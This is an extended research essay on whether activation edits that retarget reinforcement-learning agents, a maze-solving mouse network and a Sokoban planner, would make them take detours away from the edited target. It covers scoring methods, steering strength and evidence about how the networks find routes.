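Mini and colleagues accounted for the mouse's default direction by dividing the path probability after the edit by the probability before it. This ratio can show whether an edit has any effect. But if an edit raises a success rate from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and the agent still fails 97% of the time. The score compares the agent's success with the edit to its success with a real target, so it would be close to zero here if the agent usually reaches the real one.

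### When the score is useless

The score is unreliable if R and U are close together. For example, if the unedited agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, the edited agent in 84, and the agent with the real target in 85, the score is again 0.80. But the denominator is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the true gap could easily be zero. One more success in the edited runs would also raise the score to 1.

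Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that an estimated ratio is unreliable if its denominator is noisy and too close to zero. Fieller's method, the standard way to calculate a ratio's confidence limits, gives finite limits only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. A sensible minimum requirement for the score is that its denominator meets this condition.

The denominator can be small for two reasons. If both rates are high, the agent drifts to the target anyway, and the steps that lead away from the target need to oppose that drift. If both are low, the layout is too hard for the agent and needs a shorter detour.

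Experimenters should use pilot runs to discard bad layouts, then collect new runs for the score. Franz warns that reporting a ratio only when its confidence limits are finite can make the stated confidence level badly wrong. It is also better to calculate one score from success rates averaged over all layouts than to average a separate score from each layout, because a few tiny denominators could dominate the average of separate scores.

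### Varying the strength of the edit

Köhler's dog did better when the food was farther away, and Kabadayi and colleagues list the type of reward and the animal's motivation as other influences on detours. Motivation is hard to vary in a network, but experimenters can vary the strength of an edit. If a stronger edit helps the agent reach the target in the open but hinders it behind a wall, the edit is probably creating a local attraction to the target.

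There is a rival explanation, because a strong edit can also damage a network. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied edits to language models of the form

h ← h + αv

where h is a list of activations, v is a fixed direction and α is the strength. They proved for a simplified model that, as α increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. They found the same pattern in tests on real language models. A decline behind a wall could therefore be part of a general decline.

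The open layouts help to tell these explanations apart. In this invented example, the unedited and real-target rates are the same as before, and an edit of strength 2 gives the results in the earlier table:

| Strength | Success in the open | Success in the detour | Open score | Detour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
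| 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

As the strength rises from 1 to 4, the edit works better in the open but worse in the detour, as local attraction predicts. At strength 8 it fails in both, so the network is probably damaged. At strength 1 the two scores are equal, which suggests that the agent can pursue the edited target and that a stronger edit adds a pull that overrides this. An experimenter who tested only strength 4, because it worked best in the open, would have missed the evidence that the agent can pursue the target.

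*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) measures an edit's effect at regular intervals of strength and uses the largest strength at which the effect is still increasing. Experimenters could use the same method to find the upper limit of the useful range in the open layouts, then test every strength below that limit in the detours.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the preceding text. The best strength for an agent might likewise differ between an open floor and a pocket simply because the two look different, which would complicate the comparison. The probabilities of the first move can help distinguish local attraction from damage. Under local attraction, a stronger edit should shift probability from the away step specifically to the step toward the target. If the probability goes to unrelated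 moves instead, damage is more likely.

A strong edit might also damage the network's ability to detect walls while leaving the rest intact. To check for this, experimenters can apply the same edit in a winding corridor that never leads away from the target. An agent guided only by local attraction would get through, but one that could no longer detect walls would have trouble there as well as on the detour.

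### What each explanation predicts

These predictions assume that the agent passes the real-target control and that the steps away from the target go against the agent's default direction. Directional drift here means that the edit makes the agent more likely to move in one direction, wherever it is.

| Explanation | Open layout | First move in the detour | Score in the detour | Effect of a stronger edit |
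|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local attraction | Arrives | Toward the target, or none if blocked | Near or below zero | Helps in the open, hurts behind the wall |
| Directional drift | Arrives only if the target lies that way | In the favoured direction | Near or below zero, unless the route happens to suit the drift | More moves in that direction, wherever the target is |
| Path-distance sensitivity | Arrives | Away from the target | Close to the open score | Helps in both until the network is damaged |
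| Planning | Arrives | Away from the target | Close to the open score | Helps in both until the network is damaged |

The score can fall below zero because an unedited agent sometimes wanders out of a pocket, while an attracted one stays in it.

Real agents will often fall between these rows. When they do, it helps to plot the score against the number of away steps. An agent driven by local attraction should fail as soon as a layout requires one or two away steps, unless it escapes by luck. An agent with a rough sense of path distance should manage short detours and do worse as they get longer.

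## Would the retargeted maze-solving network pass?

The most obvious agent to test on detours is the cheese-seeking mouse that Mini and colleagues redirected in 2023. Nobody appears to have done this, although the mazes in their study already contained detours. Their results suggest that the edited mouse would get past some of them. When it fails, it may often be because it has gone to the top-right corner, as it learned to do in training, rather than because it is stuck at a wall beside its target.

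### The network and its edits

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, which has 3.5 million parameters. At each step, the network moves a mouse up, down, left or right, or does nothing. When the cheese is outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

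The picture of the whole maze passes through 15 convolutional layers, which compute each new value from a small patch of the layer before. After eight layers, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations arranged like a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues examined the channels as they placed the cheese in different locations, and found eleven that had positive values at the cheese's location each time.

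Their single-activation edit sets one entry in channel 55, one of these eleven, to +5.5. A second edit sets one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. In their first report, from March 2023, Mini and colleagues wrote that retargeting worked reliably in the upper right of the maze and less reliably elsewhere. In the discussion below that report, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, guessed without measuring that an edit to about eleven activations would succeed 50% of the time for the top left of a large maze and 14% for the bottom right.

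Later studies of the network have mostly examined what it represents and how it behaves without an edited target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applied the approach to another agent, which collects keys, and found no separate channels for its different targets. The eleven cheese channels may therefore be typical only of agents with a single object to find.

### Every target has one route

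Langosco and colleagues' mazes come from Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off, goes through the walls between cells in random order, and opens each one that separates cells not yet connected. The finished maze connects every cell but has no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two squares that doesn't double back. If the route to the target bends away from it, the mouse has to move away from the target to reach it.

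The number of away steps is easy to calculate. Every step changes the number of rows or columns between the mouse and the target by one, and a later step has to undo each increase. If a route has n steps and the target is m rows and columns away in total, then

away steps = (n − m) / 2

The pocket in the example grid has a 13-step route to a target three rows away, which gives the five away steps counted earlier.

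However, many of these away steps follow the mouse's drift toward the top right, so they would make a poor test. Suppose a small maze has five columns and five rows, and the target is two squares to the right of the start, behind a wall. The only route goes four squares up the left side, four along the top, four down the right side and two back to the left. Six of its 14 steps are away steps, but all six are on the way to the top-right corner. The last six steps, from that corner, all bring the mouse closer to the target, so the mouse could complete the route through habit and then local attraction, without planning.

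This problem affects every route that starts with a step away from the target, because the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and can only go up or right, the two directions it favours. Going up increases the straight-line distance to the target only if the target is on the bottom edge, and going right increases it only if the target is on the left edge.

Even steps to the left or down can be part of the mouse's habit. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made a maze in which the mouse could go up or take the route to the top-right corner, which began with a step to the left. The network gave that step a probability of 96%. This is close to a one-step detour test for the corner, and the unedited mouse passed it. The result comes from only one maze, but it suggests the mouse follows the route to the corner and doesn't simply prefer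 to go up and right.

The informative steps away from the target are therefore those after the route to the target leaves the route to the corner. Because the maze has no loops, every step along such a branch also takes the mouse farther from the corner, so its habit can't help it.

### What the average step probability hides

Mini and colleagues measured retargeting with the normalized path probability, which for a route of n steps is

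P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at that step. They aimed the edit at each open square in turn and averaged the results. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels. Editing more channels worked better even when they raised the value in the single channel. With real cheese on the target square, the probabilities were higher still, and Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that their edits miss.

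A value of 0.647 doesn't mean the mouse reaches 64.7% of targets. If the mouse made each correct move with probability 0.647, it would complete a 13-step route without a mistake only about 0.35% of the time. It could reach the target much more often than that, because it can correct a wrong move or wait a step and try again.

As in the earlier example with one difficult step, P can also look respectable when the mouse fails at detours. Suppose a 13-step route has eight steps toward the target, which the mouse takes with probability 0.95, and five away steps, which it takes with probability 0.2:

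P = (0.95⁸ × 0.2⁵)^(1/13) ≈ 0.52

The mouse has only about a 0.02% chance of walking the route directly. Whether it gets there eventually depends on what it does the other 80% of the time at each away step. If it stands still, five away steps in a row take 25 moves on average. If it steps back, and stands still only at the first of the five squares, they take about 2,265. P is 0.52 in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities of the correct moves.

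Local attraction predicts the second pattern. The network has no memory, so a mouse halfway along a corridor can't simply continue in the direction it was going. At every square, it has to choose again to move away from the target, against the pull toward it.

### Does the mouse behave as if attracted?

Mini and colleagues often describe the edit in terms of attraction. According to the March report, the network "can be attracted to a target location nearby", and Turner writes that the circuit behind cheese-seeking "locally attracts" the agent. But this wording could describe either a mouse that heads straight for a nearby target or one that finds a route to it.

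Retargeting gets weaker as targets get farther from the route to the corner, which might support attraction. In these mazes, that distance is the number of steps the mouse must take after branching off the route. Local attraction would explain the decline if longer branches contain more steps that lead away from the target. But the habit of going to the corner would also explain it, because the habit opposes every step of the branch.

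The way P is calculated would also produce some of the decline. Suppose the mouse takes each of ten steps along the route to the corner with probability 0.95, and each step after the branch with probability 0.6. P is then 0.88 for a target two steps along the branch and 0.75 for a target ten steps along it. P falls even though the edit is equally effective at every step of the branch, because the 0.95 steps make up a smaller share of the longer route.

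The evidence from straight-line distance is more direct, but it concerns real cheese. At a fork between the cheese and the corner, Mini and colleagues predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three distances. They then left out each distance in turn:

| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 81.7% |
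| Without path distance from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| None (always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |

Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. The distance may still matter, because its correlation with the path distance is 0.886 and either can largely stand in for the other. But its effect is not very stable. In the discussion of the March report, Mini and colleagues say that straight-line distance failed to help some of their predictions in a second set of 10,000 runs.

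Results also vary between networks. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three distances for 13 of Langosco and colleagues' 15 networks. A longer path to the cheese made the mouse less likely to reach it in all 13. A longer straight-line distance also made the mouse less likely to reach it in nine, but had no effect in three and slightly the opposite effect in one. The effect of straight-line distance was largest in the fifth network, the one they edited, so it may be unusually sensitive to that distance.

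Even a reliable effect of straight-line distance would be weak evidence of local attraction. It would show that nearby cheese influences the mouse more strongly, but local attraction is a claim about the direction of that influence. A mouse could respond more strongly to nearby cheese and still take the correct route to it, including the steps that lead away from the cheese.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested the network in mazes without inner walls. Cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves only in the surrounding area, and its effect on the network's later layers faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. This is strong evidence that the influence of cheese is local, but it doesn't show whether cheese draws the mouse toward it regardless of walls, because there were none. The study also decoded the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese very accurately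 from the layer that contains channel 55. But path distance is so closely related to straight-line distance in an empty maze that the network might have been representing either.

### Signs that the mouse takes the route into account

Path distance mattered in all 13 networks, which local attraction alone doesn't predict. Mini and colleagues illustrate its effect with two versions of a maze that have the same straight-line distances but different route lengths from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was far less likely to head for the cheese when the route was longer. If only straight-line distance mattered, it should have behaved the same way in both versions. The network must therefore respond to something about the walls between the fork and the cheese, although this doesn't mean it can find its way around all of them.

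The average ratio of P with the edit to P without it was above 1 at every distance from the route to the corner, which also favours pursuit. But an edit could raise P while making detours harder. In the 13-step example, suppose the unedited mouse takes each step toward the target with probability 0.6 and each step away with probability 0.3, and the edit changes these to 0.95 and 0.2. P rises from 0.46 to 0.52, a ratio of 1.14, even though each step away is now less likely.

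The way the mouse fails is more informative. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the eleven channels with ones from mazes where the cheese was in the bottom-right corner. In most of their examples, the mouse went to the top right instead. A strong local attraction should have led it to a wall or dead end facing the bottom right. The mouse seems to have ignored the new target, as it often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right.

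These examples are few, and they come from copied activations rather than the edit with +5.5. Still, they suggest a low success rate on detours would need careful interpretation, because a mouse that goes to the corner fails to pursue the edited target but also shows no sign of being drawn to it.

Trim and Grayston found similar behaviour with real cheese. In one maze, they put the cheese in the bottom left, and the network assigned a 69% probability to moving right. In another, they put the mouse in the top-right corner, and it had less than a 10% chance of stepping left toward the cheese. An edited mouse that behaved like this might be doing no worse than it would with real cheese.

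### How an edited mark could produce an away step

A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring positions, and only seven of the network's 15 convolutional layers come after the edit. The network therefore has few steps in which to number the squares outward from the edited target along a winding corridor. Pooling between the layers lets each step cover more of the maze but also blurs the walls. The final layers can combine information from the whole map. A network that started computing a route only after the edit would probably manage short detours better than long ones.

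However, the network could do much of the computation before the edit by starting from the mouse. Only one route leads to each square, so each square has a single correct first move, and the network could label the square with that move. In the five-by-five maze, the target's square would have the label "up", although the target is to the right. An edit that marked this square would only have to make the later layers read its label.

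Trim and Grayston saw something that might be the start of such a process. When they coloured the second convolutional layer by its patterns of activation, a signal for "mouse goes right" seemed to spread along one path and a signal for "mouse goes up" along another. They compared this to a flood fill, in which a colour spreads from a starting point until it meets a boundary. But they said the patterns were fuzzy and needed further investigation, and a signal can't have travelled far by the second layer. The idea is therefore speculative, but it shows how an edited mouse could take steps away from the target without estimating distances or comparing plans.

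In a comment on the March report, a reader asked why Mini and colleagues considered channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation, when it might simply encode where the network takes the cheese to be. Turner replied that changing this encoded position would count as changing the motivation. If the reader is right and the edit changes only the cheese's apparent position, the mouse should handle a detour to the edited target as well as it handles one to real cheese, provided later layers use that position in the normal way.

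The retargeted network might do worse because a single edited activation may not mark the target precisely enough. The 16 × 16 grid of activations covers a maze of up to 25 × 25 squares, so each activation corresponds to up to about 2.4 squares. Since walls are one square thick, an edited activation could fall partly on a corridor and partly on the wall beside it, or even place the target on the wrong side of the wall. An error of one square would hardly matter on an open floor, but in a maze it could put the apparent target on a different branch.

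### The signal for "up" in channel 121

A follow-up study in 2023 looked at the end of the same network. It used two mazes that differed in a single wall. The route to the cheese started upward in one and to the right in the other. Rotating both mazes gave eight versions. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two versions where the route started upward, and to 10.4 or less in the other six.

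Moving one wall changed this signal even though the cheese stayed in place, so the signal can't depend only on the straight-line direction to the cheese. The network apparently has some information about which way the route begins. This is encouraging for a detour test, but the signal was reliable only when the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, where it was during training.

The study then examined mazes in which the mouse was at a fork between the cheese and the corner and channel 121's activations added up to more than 30. When the cheese was in its usual area, the route to it almost always led up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, although this usually led away from the cheese. Channel 73 had the same relationship to going right. When its activations added up to more than 30 and the cheese was outside its usual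 area, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 33% of the time.

The later layers therefore seem to treat a high value in channel 121 as "go up", whether or not up is correct. To test this, the study put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% without the change. In 15.7% of the mazes it succeeded only with the change, and in 3.5% only without it. Some of these differences are luck, but luck would not produce such a large imbalance, so the "up" signal was preventing success more often than it was helping.

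With the cheese on the bottom edge, every step up is also an away step. Setting channel 121 to zero would remove a push toward pointless away steps, and possibly toward necessary ones too. The study didn't separate out the mazes whose route begins by going up. If the 3.5% were mainly those mazes, the channel was sometimes helping the mouse make a detour.

These results suggest another explanation for a failed detour. If the edited target is on a branch that leads down, but channel 121 continues to signal the way up to the corner, the mouse will miss the turn even if the edit has moved the apparent position of the cheese correctly. Researchers could check this by recording channels 121 and 73 during edited runs. If the edit puts the target on a branch that starts with a step up, away from the target, and channel 121 rises at that point, the later layers are receiving the correct direction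 for a detour.

### Splitting the steps

The best way to settle the question is to reanalyse the calculation by Mini and colleagues, who published their code. To obtain P for the unedited network, the edited network and real cheese, they had to compute the probability of every correct move. Someone would only have to separate moves towards the target from moves away from it before combining their probabilities, without training a network or designing a maze.

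Each step on a route either reduces or increases the straight-line distance to the target. It also lies either on the route to the top-right corner or on a branch. The most informative comparison is between steps toward the target and away steps, using only those on branches. For each group, researchers can average the probability of the correct move and calculate the score as before, with these averages in place of success rates. These invented numbers show what two of the explanations would predict:

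| Steps on branches | Unedited | Edited | Real cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the target | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| Away, under local attraction | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 / 0.40 = −0.25 |
| Away, under pursuit | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80 |

Under local attraction, the edit helps when the route leads toward the target and hurts when it leads away. Under pursuit, the edit produces about the same fraction of real cheese's effect in both groups. The comparison with real cheese matters because away steps might be more common on long branches, where the mouse is far from the part of the maze where it usually found cheese.

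Real cheese might also fail to make the away steps more probable. The score for those steps would then be useless, but the result would mean that the network's ordinary cheese-seeking doesn't lead it around walls on these branches. There would then be little reason to expect an edit that uses the same mechanism to do better.

The averages should give each maze equal weight, because a large maze contains many more routes than a small one, and routes in the same maze share many squares. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole mazes instead of individual steps. They should also report the results by the number of consecutive away steps, because an edit that raises the probability of a single away step but not of the third or fourth would get the mouse round a corner but not out of a long dead end.

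If the edit to channel 55 does badly on away steps, the next test should instead copy all eleven channels from a run with real cheese at the target and the mouse on the same square as in the edited run. The copied channels would preserve the finer pattern that real cheese produces on the 16 × 16 grid. If the mouse then takes the away steps, the original edit probably marked the target too crudely for the network to tell which side of a wall the target was on.

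## Would edits to a Sokoban agent's plan pass?

Predictions about the maze network have to rest mainly on its behaviour, because nobody has worked out in detail how it finds a route. Researchers know much more about a type of agent that plays Sokoban. They can read the route it is about to take and change that route while it plays. They don't seem to have moved one of its targets, but they have described how it finds routes in enough detail to predict what would happen if someone did.

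### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room. The player moves one square at a time and can push a box but not pull it. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has a recurrent network, which keeps some of its activations from one step to the next, unlike the maze network. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is an 8 × 8 grid that matches the squares of the room. The network runs through its layers three times for every move. Researchers can give it more time by holding the agent still at the start of a level while the network keeps running. They call these extra steps "thinking steps".

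### Reading and editing a route

Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never".

They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the network's activations. A probe takes the 32 activations g that one layer holds for a square, and computes a score for each label k:

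score of k = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Such a probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much route-finding itself. Similar probes that worked from the picture of the level did far worse. Across the whole board, the predicted labels tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan.

The probe's weights also provide a way to change the plan. Adding wₖ to a square's activations raises the score of label k there:

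g ← g + wₖ

Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan in two types of level. In one, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, three boxes stood next to targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent chose the short route. The edit added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. It also added the direction of the first move on the long route until the agent had made that move. This is a route edit, which changes the agent's intended path but not the targets.

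They designed 25 levels of each type and used each in eight orientations, which made 200. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made edits of about the same size with randomly chosen weights. The table gives average success over five probes:

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random weights | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random weights |
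|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked about 30% of the time in five of the six conditions, so merely disturbing the short route sometimes sends the agent the other way. Edits based on the trained probes worked more often in every condition, most clearly for box routes in the third layer.

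The 200 levels are weaker evidence than 200 separate designs. If the network responds the same way to all eight orientations of a design, the 80.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points instead of five or six. Even so, chance would not explain the gap between 80.6% and 4.1%.

### What a route edit leaves untested

The "never" labels act as a barrier that exists only inside the network. Bush and colleagues used them to block a path in the agent's plan, much as Tolman and Honzik blocked a path in a maze. The agent usually took the remaining path. The edit supplied only the first move of that path, so the network had to find the rest.

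On a grid, if one of two routes to the same square is four steps longer, it contains two more steps that lead away from that square. The edit can have supplied only one of these, so the agent must have taken at least one other. But the steps leading away may come late in the route, whereas a detour layout puts them at the start. Bush and colleagues did not sort their levels by where these steps came.

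The test also used real targets, which the agent could see throughout. Success therefore shows that the agent can reach a real target by an unusual route, but not that it would pursue an edited one.

When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" labels and supplied only directions, the edits worked less well, and the drop was much larger for agent routes than for box routes. They also varied the number of squares on the long route that were given directions, from zero to three. Extra directions helped weak edits but harmed strong ones, perhaps because they moved the activations too far from anything the network normally produces. The version with no directions is the most useful model for a detour test, because an agent that took the long route would have found the first move itself, as well as the rest.

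Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) objected in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that most of these handmade levels don't require long-term planning. They used another network of the same design and edited the next push in difficult standard levels instead. The agent made the intended push in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and required only one to work, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Much of the difference came from pushes that would have left a box stuck, which the agent tended not to make even when the edit was meant to cause them.

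In a nearly empty level, an edit steered a box for four steps and then stopped. The agent abandoned the edited route and pushed the box to its target by a shorter one. The target still determined where the box was going, and the edit affected the route only while it was active.

Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closer to testing for a step away from the target that the edit does not supply. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box straight onto its target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent loses the level. The agent has to push the box aside, away from the target, and come back for it later. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of 200 such levels.

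In one version of the edit, Bush and colleagues marked only the agent's own step into the corridor, across the target square. This was highly successful in the second layer. The edit contained no direction for the box, so the network itself must have found the push away from the target. But that push served to clear the agent's path, so it still isn't evidence about whether the network would pursue an edited target.

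### Detours to real targets

An edited agent can pass a detour test only if its network can find detours. Bush and colleagues give five examples in which, after the agent's first step, they added a wall across the route it had planned for a box. In each, the probe soon showed a new route round the wall. One box had been directly above its target, and its new route went right, down, left and up. This route therefore began by leading away from the target, and later went past it before turning back.

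Bush and colleagues also removed walls to open shortcuts, and the plan changed to use the shortcut in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. A failure to use a new shortcut would therefore not prove that this agent had memorized its route. These are selected examples, not success rates, but they make it likely that the agent would pass at least some real-target controls.

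The network needs time to find a route. In another set of levels, the agent could block a corridor by mistake. It solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without any thinking steps, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. The probes showed a planned path growing backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changed once this path reached the entrance. Experimenters should therefore switch on an edited target several thinking steps before they let the agent move. Otherwise, the agent may push a box the wrong way only because the path has not yet reached it.

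Thinking steps would also help with scoring. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the agent often walks in a circle before it touches a box, usually within the first five steps of a level. Training seems to have encouraged this because circling gives the network time to improve its plan. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early circles. An observer counting the agent's own steps might mistake a circle for the start of a detour, so scoring the box's movements is safer.

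### How the network extends a path

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and classified 59 as path channels. Most of these are active on squares from which a box or the agent will move in a particular direction, and some combine several directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while long-term channels cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead.

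The network builds a box's route from both ends. Small grids of weights, called kernels, take the picture of the level as input and start pieces of path at the boxes and targets. Other kernels then extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, more strongly in a straight line than round a corner. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describe these kernels in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* as part of a learned transition model, because they encode how each possible move changes a position. The process resembles a breadth-first wave, except that it runs from both ends and leaves directions on the squares instead of step counts.

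When a path runs into a wall, the wall square gets a negative activation. The kernels that extended the path carry this negative value back along it, and the path fades. In one large level, the path from the target went straight up, turned right and hit a wall. It faded back to an earlier junction, and the network extended a different branch, which connected with the path from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall.

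They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, in cases where a path had faded next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive stopped the neighbouring square from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. Negative values also serve other purposes in short-term channels, which may explain the lower figure.

If two directions remain possible for a box, the short-term channels for those directions suppress each other, so a small difference between them grows until only one direction is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

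Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels carry the plan from step to step by erasing their memory. At each step, they replaced the channels' stored activations with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the loss was still 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the memory that the agent needs for difficult levels. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels.

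### Why the agent took the longer of two paths

In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent choose a path of 13 squares over one of seven. They wrote both paths into the network's starting state, leaving out the last two squares of each, and the network completed both. The longer path reached the target with a stronger activation, because the kernels for straight lines completed it, and it then suppressed the shorter one. When they left out three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter, the shorter path won.

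The network therefore usually chooses the shorter route because it connects sooner, not because the network compares the lengths of finished routes. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans, and dropping a path that hits a wall is a simple evaluation. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The later work found that partial paths compete, which is more than a single spreading signal but less than a comparison of complete routes.

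The competition depends on how strongly and how soon a path connects. Straight-line distance doesn't affect this directly, but it may influence where the network extends paths first. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that paths tend to grow toward boxes and targets no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, and could not explain why. Some of the kernels that read the picture also detect whether a target lies a few squares away in a given direction. Either effect could send a path into a pocket in the wall. Negative values from the wall should then clear the path, provided the agent hasn't already pushed the box.

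### What an edited target should do behind a wall

No published experiment on this type of agent appears to have moved a target to a new square by editing activations. In slides for the 2026 talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they want to reliably tell whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They show edits to plans but none to targets.

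The closest test is in the 2024 study, where Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target would receive the next box, then used it to edit the network. The agent's action changed as intended in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% if they counted the best of several alternatives. This is weak evidence that target edits fail, because the edit chose among existing targets and the probe was not very accurate. The probe may also have detected a result of the plan. If the network selects a path first, and the end of that path determines the next target, changing the target readout would not change the path.

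The following is therefore a prediction, and it depends on where the edit enters the network. Eight channels mainly represent the positions of targets, boxes and the agent. The obvious edit would lower the target signal in these channels at the real target and raise it at the new square. This would probably do little, even on an open floor, because the kernels that start paths take the picture as direct input, and every layer receives the picture again each time the network runs. The real target would still start paths, and the edited target might start none. However, removing one of the eight channels made a difference in 18 of 20 levels, so the rest of the network evidently uses that channel, which is some reason to doubt the prediction.

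An edit to the encoded picture would certainly work, but it would be uninformative. The part of the network that encodes the picture x computes

e = W₂ ∗ (W₁ ∗ x + b₁) + b₂

where ∗ stands for convolution. There is nothing nonlinear in this formula. If painting a target onto the picture changes x by Δx, it changes e by exactly W₂ ∗ W₁ ∗ Δx. An edit that adds this amount to e is the same, for every later layer, as showing the agent a real target. The edited agent would match the real-target control in every layout, whatever method it used to get there.

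The most informative edit would start a path at the new target by marking the open squares around it with the direction that leads into it, and cancelling the corresponding marks around the real target. Experimenters would have to repeat this each time the network runs. The kernels should then extend the path backward from the new target, along open squares and around the wall, until it meets the path from the box. If they do, the edited agent should pass a detour test.

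| What the edit changes | Prediction on an open floor | Prediction behind a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that represent targets | Little effect | Little effect |
| The encoded picture | Same as a real target | Same as a real target |
| Path channels next to the new target | Box arrives | Box arrives, if the edit is neither too weak nor too strong |

A weak edit should fail on long detours first. In levels much larger than those in training, the agent's planned paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues made them last longer by multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2, which let the agent solve larger levels.

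A very strong edit might fail for the opposite reason. If it overwhelms the negative values at the wall, the network may draw a path through the wall, as it did when Taufeeque and colleagues forced those values to be positive. The agent would then push the box against the wall and leave it there. This behavior would look just like local attraction, even if experimenters varied the edit's strength. They could tell the difference by checking the path channels, which would contain a complete route with an impossible step.

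### A pocket for a box

The example pocket for walking agents would not work for a box. With the box at (3,3), directly under the wall, the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it south. The box needs to start one square lower, at (3,2), so the agent can stand above it. The grid also needs an extra column on the east side and an extra row on the south side, because the agent has to stand behind the box each time the route turns. This version is eight squares wide and seven high, so it fits into the agent's usual room.

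The target stays at (3,6). One shortest route for the box takes 12 pushes: one square south, three east, five north and three west. The first four are away steps and raise the box's straight-line distance from the target from 4 to 5.83. The box can't go round the west side, because the agent would have no room to push it back east.

If the agent instead pushes the box north, toward the target, the box ends up against the wall and can never leave the pocket, so that one push loses the level. An animal at a fence can recover from such a mistake, but the agent can't, so a pass means that it got the box out of the pocket without once pushing the box toward the target.

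The other three boxes can start on targets in the eighth row. In the edited runs, the fourth box has no visible target, which never happened in training. The network might also push that box off the edited square, since the picture would still show an ordinary box on an ordinary floor. The run should therefore count as a success as soon as the box reaches the square.

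## Have edits to other agents faced a detour?

Nobody appears to have tested any other agent with an edited target behind a wall either, but several studies have come close by editing the places an agent is drawn to, the direction of its goal or the passages it can use.

### Regions that resemble the goal

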